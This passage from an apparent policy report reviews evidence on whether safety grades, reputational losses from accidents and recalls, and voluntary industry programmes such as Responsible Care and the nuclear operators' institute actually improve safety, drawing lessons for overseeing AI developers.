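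Jin and Leslie used hospital records to check whether restaurants had become cleaner. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. They estimated that compulsory grade cards had cut these admissions by about 20%. They concluded that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so restaurants must have improved their hygiene.

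### The dispute over food poisoning

This result became a standard argument for grading. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader counted nearly 30 places around the world that had adopted restaurant grades since 2003. Officials and commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates the researchers found. The researchers had accepted the result themselves until they tried to plan an experiment around it.

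One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit Southern California and peaked around 1994, according to hospital records going back to 1983 and the illness reports that the state's doctors and laboratories must file. The main cause appeared to be contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers introduced testing and vaccination, and cases fell across the region for the rest of the decade.

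Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades, but its salmonella rate followed almost the same path as Los Angeles's and fell twice as fast in 1998.

| Year | Los Angeles, reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
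| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran the original model on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but the estimated effect was about as large as in Los Angeles.

They also found a flaw in the model itself. It used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a comparison, because restaurant hygiene should not affect them. After the cards came in, food-poisoning admissions fell by about 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, and other digestive admissions rose by 8% or 9% in both, so the cards seem to have made no difference. But the original model used a single trend for both kinds of illness outside Los Angeles, a fall of about 5%. Compared with that trend, Los Angeles seemed to have an unusually large fall in food poisoning and an unusually large rise in other digestive illness. The model added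 these two gaps together, which produced an estimate that the cards had cut food-poisoning admissions by about 24%.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen relative to central and northern California. They agreed that the fall was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested this might be because the Los Angeles grades had made restaurants safer across the region.

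That explanation is hard to believe. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, pointed out that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the fall began in 1994, four years before the grades. Los Angeles also had to inspect more than 20,000 restaurants, so the cards went up gradually. Any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread slowly, yet the model shows the full benefit across the region in the first three months. Handan-Nader and Ho also reported that Jin and Leslie now considered the corrected model's results more trustworthy.

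Grades may still affect health. In the comparison with Southern California, the corrected estimate for compulsory cards is zero, but the data also fit a fall of up to about 18%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledged in an earlier version of their paper that sounder methods could miss a substantial effect. Los Angeles had only about 300 to 430 of these admissions a year, and a single outbreak can swing the total.

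The experiment that prompted the re-analysis is better evidence because researchers randomised the introduction of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. According to Handan-Nader and Ho, who helped to run it, the trial had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in illness but found no evidence of a health benefit.

New York City's experience is harder to interpret. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, found that after the city introduced letter grades in 2010, its salmonella rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. But the rate also fell by 7.5% a year in the surrounding counties, compared with 8.8% in the city. Cleaner city restaurants may have protected commuters, as Firestone and Hedberg suggested, or something else may have reduced salmonella throughout the area.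 The city had also changed how often it inspected restaurants and made fines more likely, so even the decline within the city may not be due to the letters.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, so those findings stand. The Los Angeles grades changed what customers bought and the scores inspectors recorded, but it is unclear whether the grades changed how many people fell ill.

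### When nearly everyone gets an A

Restaurant grades, like the old side-impact ratings for cars, become less useful once nearly everyone has the top one. NBC 7 San Diego found that 96.4% of inspections in Los Angeles County and 99.2% in San Diego County scored 90 or above, so an A in San Diego gives a customer almost no help in choosing between restaurants. The share in Santa Clara County was 57.5%, but the counties mark differently, so these figures don't show where restaurants are cleanest.

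The result also depends on who inspects. Jin and Lee, in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied Florida inspections from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant tended to report 27% more violations than those who had been before. This was because inspectors paid closer attention on a first visit and because restaurants learned what a particular inspector cared about and concentrated on that. An AI developer that works with the same outside tester for years could similarly learn the tester's habits.

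A warning about the worst performers may be more useful than a grade that nearly everyone gets. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that showing San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. An alert shown only on the pages of restaurants with poor scores reduced those intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert also became less likely to receive a second one.

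### Reputation without a grade

Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to keep clean even before anyone posted grades. A chain, like a company with many products, can lose customers everywhere over one failure. In a summary for the magazine *Choices*, they reported that chain restaurants had better hygiene on average than independent ones before grade cards were introduced.

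But a chain's franchised branches tended to be dirtier than those it owned itself. A franchised branch belongs to a local owner, who keeps all the money saved by cleaning less but bears only part of the damage to the chain's name. This is the problem of collective reputation within a single brand, and a developer that lets other companies sell products under its model's name could face it too.

Jin and Leslie also compared areas with many repeat customers to areas with few, and found that repeat business affected how strongly reputation encouraged good hygiene, in both chains and independent restaurants. A restaurant that serves mostly tourists loses little business when it disappoints one, because most of them wouldn't have returned anyway.

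Hygiene scores rose significantly once the county posted grades, so reputation alone had left room for improvement. Jin and Leslie's evidence on reputation also comes mostly from inspection scores, but their chain comparison uses scores from before the grade cards, when inspectors had no reason to help a restaurant get an A.

### Surgeons who could choose their patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, so that patients could find the safest hospitals and surgeons. A surgeon could lower the published rate by operating better or by declining the patients most likely to die.

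Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk. On average, 2.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away half of the high-risk group, 1.8 of the remaining 90 will die, and the death rate falls from 2.8% to 2%. The surgeon is no more skilled, and the ten patients turned away must find another surgeon or go without the operation.

Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were. This reduces the temptation but does not remove it, because a surgeon examining a patient can notice risks that the formula leaves out.

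Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by following all elderly patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack, not only those who had surgery. A hospital can choose whom to operate on, but it has little influence over who has a heart attack. They compared patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after the report cards.

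The report cards' one good effect was to match patients better with hospitals. But surgery also shifted towards healthier patients. Overall, spending rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. The study concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards left patients and society worse off. Ho and colleagues cite it as a case of harm caused by hospitals selecting their patients. Someone looking only at published death rates could have missed this harm, because those rates often left out the patients who were hurt most.

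### Nursing homes that reported on themselves

Since 2008 the US government has rated nursing homes from one to five stars. One part of the rating is based on visits by state inspectors. For years the homes themselves supplied the data for the other two parts, staffing levels and quality measures such as how many residents had serious falls.

Nursing homes' inspection results often disagreed with their other ratings. In 2014 the New York Times looked at the 50 or so homes on a federal watch list for poor care, which regulators draw up from inspection results. Nearly two-thirds had four or five stars for staffing and quality measures.

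Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) checked nursing homes' figures on falls against hospital bills. They identified about 150,000 falls that had sent residents to hospital with major injuries, of which the homes had reported only 57.5%. At that rate, a home with 17 serious falls would report about 10 and look no worse than a home that had 10 and reported them all. Some homes may have left falls out through carelessness rather than to improve their stars, but the rating is just as misleading either way.

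The government has since taken staffing figures from payroll records, which it can audit. That fixes the staffing measure, but homes may also neglect whatever the rating leaves out. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that after an earlier federal scheme began publishing some quality measures, homes improved on those and got worse on others that it did not publish. Carmakers had similarly neglected the passenger side until IIHS graded it.

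Star ratings also have to influence where people go. Werner and colleagues (2012), as summarised by Ho and colleagues, found that report cards led patients to choose higher-rated nursing homes, but that the effect was "minimal". An ill person who needs a bed near relatives this week may have little choice.

### How to read a safety grade

Three questions help to separate a safer product from a better score:

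1. Who takes the measurements, and does that person gain or lose anything from the result?
2. Can the graded party choose which cases count, or repeat the test until it passes?
3. Has an outcome outside the score improved too, compared with similar places or firms that had no grade?

| Grade | Who measures? | Can the graded party choose the cases? | Did an outside outcome improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
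| Side-impact ratings for cars | An institute funded by insurers | No, but it can design for a known test | Drivers of cars rated good died less often in side crashes |
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | County inspectors, who seem to have rounded some scores up | Mostly not, though owners could pay $161 for one extra inspection a year | Probably not by as much as 20%; a smaller gain is possible |
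| Heart surgery report cards | The state, using hospitals' records | Yes, by declining high-risk patients | No, heart patients' health got worse |
| Nursing-home stars | Inspectors for one part, the homes for much of the rest | Yes, by leaving out falls | Hospital bills revealed many falls that the homes had not reported |

The third question is hardest to answer when the harm is rare. A few hundred hospital admissions a year were too few to settle the argument about Los Angeles, and nobody can yet count catastrophes caused by AI before and after a developer improves its score. For rare harms, a reader has to rely more on the first two questions or look at less serious failures that happen often enough to count.

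A developer's system card is most like the nursing homes' own reports, so a good result in one needs support from evidence the developer did not produce. An outside test of an AI model deserves more trust if the tester chooses the tasks, can publish a bad result without losing pay or access, and examines the version customers will use. Even then, the result needs to be checked against what the model does after release.

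## What an accident costs the firm and its rivals

Without a safety grade to warn them beforehand, many customers learn how careful a firm is only when an aircraft crashes or a manufacturer recalls its cars. The firm then pays for repairs, fines and compensation, and may also lose customers who no longer trust it. If losing those customers would cost enough, fear of an accident gives firms a reason to do more than the law requires.

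### Estimating the cost from share prices

Economists usually estimate the cost with an event study, which measures how much a piece of news moved a company's share price. Investors value a company by the profits they expect from it, so a sudden fall in the price shows how much profit they think the news will cost.

Share prices also move for unrelated reasons, so researchers first estimate how the price would have moved without the news. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its shares usually move by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%. On the day it announces a recall, the market rises by 1% and the company's shares fall by 4%. Without the recall, the shares would probably have risen by 1.2%, so the recall cost the company 5.2% of its value, or $520 million. Researchers average many such events because other news may have affected the price on any one day.

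Researchers then subtract the costs they can count. If repairs, fines and compensation will come to $120 million, the remaining $400 million is the estimated loss of reputation. This estimate may be too high, because it also includes any costs the researchers overlook, such as stricter regulation in future.

*Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* applies this subtraction to companies caught falsifying their accounts. For every $100 million of value these companies lost, about $24.6 million corrected a share price that false accounts had inflated. Expected fines and legal settlements accounted for $8.8 million. The remaining $66.6 million was lost reputation, more than seven times the legal penalties.

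The method shows a much smaller loss of reputation when the victims are outsiders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much value as the legal penalties cost them, which left almost no loss of reputation. Accounting fraud deceives investors, who can refuse to put more money into the company, while pollution mostly hurts neighbours, who may buy nothing from it. An AI developer's board could therefore have good reason to fear for the company's reputation after a failure of buyer-facing safety, but much less reason after one of third-party safety.

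### Recalled drugs and cars

The best-known evidence that recalls damage reputations comes from *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985). It found that shareholders in drug and car companies lost far more than the direct cost of destroying or repairing the recalled products, twelve times as much by one of its estimates. Rival companies' shares also fell.

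Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the result for cars in a reply, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. After correcting problems in the car data, they found little evidence that a recall significantly affected the shares of the carmaker or its rivals. They did not revisit the drug results. A difference between cars and drugs is plausible, since carmakers often fix a recalled car free of charge and customers may think little of it, whereas a drug company may have to withdraw a medicine that people took because they trusted it.

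A much larger study, *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, covers 1,460 recalls of many kinds that American agencies announced between 1990 and 2014. The recalling companies' shares fell significantly, by amounts that varied between industries. But their rivals' shares rose briefly, which suggests investors expected the rivals to gain more from customers switching brands than they would lose from distrust spreading to them.

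Even a large loss deters carelessness only in proportion to how likely it is. For the company that would lose $520 million in a recall, extra testing that cut the chance of a recall from 3% to 1% would save shareholders $10.4 million on average (2% of $520 million). A board that cared only about profit would pay no more than that for the testing, however much the defect might harm other people.

### Airlines after a crash

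Plane crashes are sudden and public, and insurers pay most of the direct costs. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) pointed out that airlines cannot insure against losing passengers, so lost demand is the part of the penalty that might make them careful. They compared passenger numbers after American crashes from 1960 to 1985 with the numbers they would have expected without a crash. Crashes had little or no effect on demand before the government deregulated the airlines in 1978, and only a weak effect afterwards.

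Airlines' share values fell after crashes, but by only about $4.5 million on average. Even at $1 million per life, a crash that killed 50 people would do $50 million of harm, eleven times that loss. Borenstein and Zimmerman concluded that the loss to shareholders was small compared with the cost to society.

In *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, the transport economist Ian Savage reviews this research and puts the drop in demand that Borenstein and Zimmerman estimated at about 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, spread over the period after the crash. The true effect may be larger, because an airline may cut its fares to win passengers back. Another study found that airlines in Taiwan that had an accident lost about 22% of their traffic for two and a half months, or more than half a month's traffic in total. The other airlines temporarily lost about 5%.

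These averages mix careless airlines with unlucky ones. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, separated crashes that were the airline's fault from the rest. Shares fell significantly only when the airline was to blame, so investors seem to have distinguished carelessness from bad luck. Mitchell and Maloney attributed part of the fall to higher insurance premiums and the rest to lost reputation. The premiums matter because an insurer can find out more about an airline's maintenance than a passenger can.

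Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, also found large movements in airline share prices after accidents, but they attributed these to short-term trading by investors. They concluded that the losses did not directly motivate airlines to improve safety.

Savage's economic model shows why the size of the airline's own loss matters. Let S be the chance that a flight avoids a crash, e(S) the cost of prevention, and D what a crash costs the airline, including fines, compensation and lost business. The expected cost of safety per flight is

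e(S) + (1 − S) × D.

An airline that wanted only to minimise its own costs would add precautions until preventing one more crash cost as much as a crash would cost the airline. If a crash costs the airline $50 million and costs everyone together $200 million, the airline would reject a precaution that prevents one crash for $60 million. Passengers could make up the difference by paying more to fly with a safer airline, but only if they could tell which airlines were safer.

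A firm also has less reason to protect its reputation when it may not survive to benefit from it. A 1990 study of 35 American airlines, which Savage summarises, found that when profitability fell from average to one standard deviation below average, the accident rate was 7.5% higher. The relationship held for small and medium-sized airlines but not for the largest. Accidents can also cause financial trouble, so it is hard to tell which came first.

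### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

In September 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Buyers punished other German carmakers that the regulators had not accused. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) compared changes in these companies' American sales with those of non-German carmakers, and combined this with a model of what car buyers want. They estimated that the scandal lowered the value buyers placed on a car from the other German companies by $2,057 on average, and cut those companies' annual sales by 34.6%.

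Those companies' actual American sales fell by much less than a third in 2016. The 34.6% compares sales with what the model predicts they would have been without the damage to reputation, so it depends heavily on the model. In an earlier version of the study, Bachmann and colleagues estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost sales of about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. Distrust of German carmakers caused most of the loss, and a move away from diesel added to it. Customers who left Volkswagen for another German brand offset part of it.

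Buyers had some grounds for suspicion. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay more than $2 billion to settle American claims that its diesels had also cheated. What looks like unfair damage to innocent rivals may therefore have come partly from buyers' reasonable guesses about how the industry behaved.

The scandal is an unusual case of buyers reacting to harm to third parties, since the extra pollution affected anyone who breathed it. But owners had their own reasons to be angry, because Volkswagen had deceived them and their cars lost resale value. The company still sold more vehicles worldwide in 2016 than any other carmaker. Penalties and settlements eventually cost it more than €30 billion, and probably punished it more than its customers did.

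### When customers cannot easily leave

An unhappy car buyer can choose from dozens of brands, but an airline buying large passenger jets must choose mainly between Boeing and Airbus.

Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Regulators around the world grounded the model, and the American regulator did so for 20 months. Boeing's shares fell by about 11% in the two trading days after the second crash.

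Airlines cancelled hundreds of orders, but many stayed with Boeing. In June 2019, with the aircraft still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them. Ryanair ordered 75 more in December 2020, and United ordered 200 in 2021. Airbus had already sold several years' production of its competing model, so an airline that left Boeing would have waited years for delivery and might also have had to retrain its pilots.

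Some of those airlines probably used Boeing's troubles to negotiate a lower price. A damaged reputation can therefore cost a firm money even if it keeps its customers, and a count of cancelled orders would not include that loss.

The grounding of the 737 MAX and its consequences cost Boeing about $20 billion, much of it in compensation to airlines that could not fly their aircraft or take delivery of new ones. The loss began with an order from regulators rather than with customers leaving, and it did not end Boeing's safety problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not refitted four bolts. The American regulator then limited how many of the jets Boeing could build.

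Businesses that buy AI models also have only a few leading suppliers, but they have less reason to stay with one they distrust. They can often switch to another model in weeks or months, unless they have built many products around the old one.

### Policing rivals or relying on them

A firm has a commercial reason to help prevent a rival's accident if the accident would make customers lose trust in the whole industry, as happened with German cars. It has no such reason if the rival's customers would simply switch to its own products.

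Such a collective reputation can lead firms to police one another, or it can lead each firm to leave safety spending to the others. Suppose four equal firms share a reputation, and one of them could spend $10 million on safety that would save the industry $24 million in expected losses. Each firm's share of the savings would be $6 million, so the firm that spent the $10 million would lose $4 million overall and would not do it alone.

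Its three rivals, however, would gain $18 million between them, so they would profit from policing the firm. They could cover the $4 million shortfall and still have $14 million left to pay inspectors, or they could threaten to expel the firm from a trade body it needs.

In an industry of 24 equal firms, the same policing would bring each firm only $1 million. The firms would still gain $24 million in total, but each would prefer another firm to organise and pay for the work. Policing is therefore more likely when there are few firms and they can inspect one another and punish careless firms. American nuclear operators, who began inspecting one another after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, came close to meeting these conditions. Frontier AI developers are also few, which should help, but they keep the details of their models secret from one another.

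### Why airlines do not advertise safety

Airlines rarely mention safety in their advertisements. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, cites a historian's finding that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke with the custom in the 1980s and advertised its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that the episode finally persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe".

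Mainstream airlines in the same region have safety records that statisticians cannot tell apart, even though passengers care about safety. In a 1978 study that Savage cites, people rated 30 common risks, and commercial aviation scored highest for dread, well above handguns and motorcycles. Airlines also have a reason, in theory, to offer different levels of safety, since this could help them avoid a price war, as different levels of quality do for the two firms in Ronnen's model.

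Savage attributes this mainly to how little passengers can observe about an airline's safety. Crashes are so rare that a few years without one say little about an airline, and their causes are often bizarre. Passengers can't see how well an airline trains its pilots or maintains its aircraft, and even experts don't know exactly how this work reduces crashes. An airline that spent more on safety would therefore struggle to charge for it. Boasting about a low crash rate would also seem tasteless and might put people off flying, so airlines hint at their safety instead, for example by advertising how experienced their mechanics are.

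Gioino thinks Anthropic is making the mistake that airlines learned to avoid. One of its television advertisements showed a burning house, facial recognition scanning a crowd and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he had taken it for satire. Gioino argues that the public would remember the danger of AI in general rather than Anthropic's care, but gives no sales figures to support this. The comparison with airlines is weaker for corporate customers, who can privately ask a developer for evidence of safety.

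Flying has not become dangerous even though airlines say little about safety. Regulation sets a minimum, and Savage suggests that passengers can recognise a notoriously bad airline even if they cannot rank the good ones. Fear of becoming notorious gives an airline a reason not to fall far behind its rivals, but no reason to get ahead of them. To lift AI developers above the legal minimum, a safety reputation would also have to reward those that are safer than their rivals.

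Airlines with very different safety records sometimes compete on the same route. Between 2000 and 2007, the risk of dying on a flight was about 1 in 14 million for airlines from traditionally rich countries and about 1 in 800,000, or some 17 times higher, for those from the poorest group of countries. Passengers can easily see which country an airline is from, so they can act on this difference without studying crash statistics. Savage knew of no research on whether they do, or on how much less the riskier airline has to charge.

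## Voluntary safety programmes in chemicals and nuclear power

People who live beside a chemical plant or a nuclear reactor have less power over the company than airline passengers, who can switch airlines if they doubt one's safety. Many residents buy nothing from the company, yet a leak could kill them. In each industry, companies responded to a disaster by setting up a voluntary programme that went further than the law. Members of the chemical programme cut pollution no faster than other companies, while reactors became much more reliable in the years after the nuclear programme began.

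### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the reputation of the whole industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant could tell chemical companies apart, so a careful company could do little on its own to restore its reputation.

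The Canadian chemical industry introduced a programme called Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 its counterparts in 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. In a chapter for the National Academies, Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

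American members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, emergency planning and dealings with customers, but set no required level of performance. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could in practice comply by using less office paper. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

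Programmes like this could still work without penalties. Chief executives might be ashamed to lag behind their peers, and engineers could learn from one another at the association's many meetings. But a careless company could join for the reputation and change nothing. Membership might even protect the company, because after an accident it could claim to have followed accepted practice.

### Whether members polluted less

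King and Lenox tested these possibilities with the government's Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories report the toxic chemicals they release. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry.

Large companies and those with well-known names were more likely to join, as expected of firms with a reputation to protect. But so were companies that polluted more than others in their line of business. From 1990, non-members raised their yearly rate of pollution reduction by about 11 percentage points, while members raised theirs by only about 2. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully advertise great progress even though its programme had not measurably reduced members'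 emissions.

Members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture, such as reporting their emissions more fully or facing harder engineering problems. King and Lenox therefore also compared companies that joined or left during the period with their own earlier records, and the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This test was weak because few companies changed status. It gave no sign that the programme helped, but it did not confirm that it did harm.

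*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used more years of data and a better way of separating the programme's effect from the effect of the kind of company that joined. It covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains part of the method using Dow Chemical as an example. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey makes the whole company more likely to join, but does not directly make its Louisiana plant cleaner. If pollution from Louisiana plants whose owners faced such pressure elsewhere then differs from that of similar plants, membership is the likely reason.

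By this method, plants owned by members released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. The average plant cut its pollution by 4% a year, so membership offset nearly four years of such cuts. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, found no average effect in most versions of the analysis and an increase of 7% to 9% in several others.

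### Fewer accidents, but no less pollution

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members to similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66. The larger estimate is reliable only if government pressure over pollution affected accidents solely by leading companies to join. The same pressure could also have led them to replace old equipment, so the smaller figure is safer to use.

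Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year. A presentation of the research, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the American industry's total accident losses at $3 billion to $5 billion a year, so those savings equalled roughly 4% to 6% of the total.

The most likely reason the programme reduced accidents but not pollution is that accidents harm the company itself, while routine pollution falls mostly on its neighbours. The presentation describes the accidents as work-related ones that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Such an accident injures the company's own staff and may wreck its equipment and stop production, so advice on preventing one is worth money to the company. The programme seems to have helped companies do what was already in their financial interest, and to have done little where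 the benefit went to outsiders.

### What outside audits added

The industry accepted that self-assessment had not convinced people. It said in its reply to the research, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005, every American member had to be certified by an outside body.

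This change lets researchers test what outside audits add to a programme that lacked them. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after 2005 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so this second study could have missed a modest benefit.

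Research on ISO 14001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its effect on the environment, is more favourable to audits. A company may declare that it meets the standard, but a site must pass an outside audit to be certified, and further audits every year. Setting up the system and passing the first audit cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per site.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American sites subject to clean-air law, 151 of them certified. The average site broke the law in 11.4% of months in 2000 and 2001. They estimated that certification cut this share by 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months over the two years. In a companion study, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), they found that certified sites also reduced their emissions more than others.

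An improvement of two-thirds of the average violation rate is surprisingly large for a certificate that does not require a site to show any improvement. Only 4% of the sites were certified, and these early adopters may have been unusually well run. Potoski and Prakash adjusted for each site's past record and likelihood of seeking certification, but no adjustment can account for every reason a manager volunteers. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020) acknowledges that other researchers have been less optimistic about environmental management systems.

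Comparing the two programmes does not show that outside audits explain the difference in their results. The programmes attracted different companies in different industries, and the compliance study measured lawbreaking whereas the studies of Responsible Care measured pollution and accidents. Stronger evidence comes from Responsible Care's own adoption of audits, because far less else differed, and its members' results did not measurably change. An audit of a management system can confirm that a company has a plan for reducing pollution without confirming that the plan is ambitious. The audits that Illinois will require of AI developers have the same weakness.

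### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Little radiation escaped. Operators at Davis-Besse in Ohio had faced a stuck valve of the same type 18 months earlier and recovered, but the lesson never reached the staff at Three Mile Island.

By the end of 1979, American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, inspect plants and share safety lessons. Every company that runs an American power reactor belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends around two weeks at a plant, watching people work and checking documents. The team then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

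INPO does not publish the ratings, but its head has presented them at a yearly meeting of the companies' chief executives, where they all see how each company's plants did. Low ratings also cost a company money, because its insurer takes them into account when setting premiums. The companies jointly own this insurer, which covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacing lost electricity. Each company therefore helps to pay for accidents at the others and has a reason to want a careless one to improve.

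Customers play almost no part in INPO's programme. In the 1980s, most households had to buy electricity from one local company and could not see its rating. INPO relied on a company's reputation among industry executives and insurers, who knew far more than the public and could do something about a bad plant.

INPO also relied on the government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a reactor, and Joseph Rees, who wrote the main history of INPO, called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant. In one of those cases, the NRC ordered a shutdown.

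The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed it. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting it to change. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president wrote to the owner's board early the next year, condemning the company's management, and its president soon resigned. Private pressure was much more effective once the plant was losing money.

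### Whether the institute made reactors safer

In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong, according to INPO's figures. By 2010, a typical reactor had no such shutdowns in a year. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, according to federal statistics.

These are signs of well-run plants, though they do not directly measure the chance of a meltdown. It is also hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because all the companies joined at about the same time, leaving no American non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention that programmes in concentrated industries generally have this problem, and give it as one reason for studying Responsible Care. Reactors abroad are a poor comparison group, because after the 1986 Chernobyl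 disaster the world's operators founded an association that copied INPO's visits.

Regulation is the most serious rival explanation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better equipment, control rooms and operator training while INPO was starting its inspections. INPO's influence also depended partly on the NRC, so it may not make sense to divide the credit between them.

Experience must account for some of the gain too, because new reactors often have early problems and many American reactors opened in the 1970s and 1980s. Ageing has the opposite effect, since old parts fail more often unless the owner replaces them. Learning from experience is only partly a rival explanation to INPO's influence, because INPO existed to make sure every company learned from one company's mistake.

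Companies also profit from keeping their reactors running. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $30 per megawatt-hour, each day of shutdown costs its owner $720,000 in revenue. From the late 1990s, as states opened their electricity markets to competition, about half of American reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, linked these changes to a 10% rise in operating performance. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, and found that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and improved by some measures. But much of the fall in automatic shutdowns came before these sales, so market competition cannot explain that part of the fall.

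The profit motive helps most with faults that interrupt production. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving about a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. The owner had obtained permission to delay an inspection to keep the reactor running. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves some of the credit for safer reactors, but it worked under unusual conditions. The utilities that ran the plants had local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor take their customers. A serious accident would also destroy the owner's multibillion-dollar plant, whereas an AI developer would still have its model after it helped someone attack a stranger.

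### Heading off a stricter law

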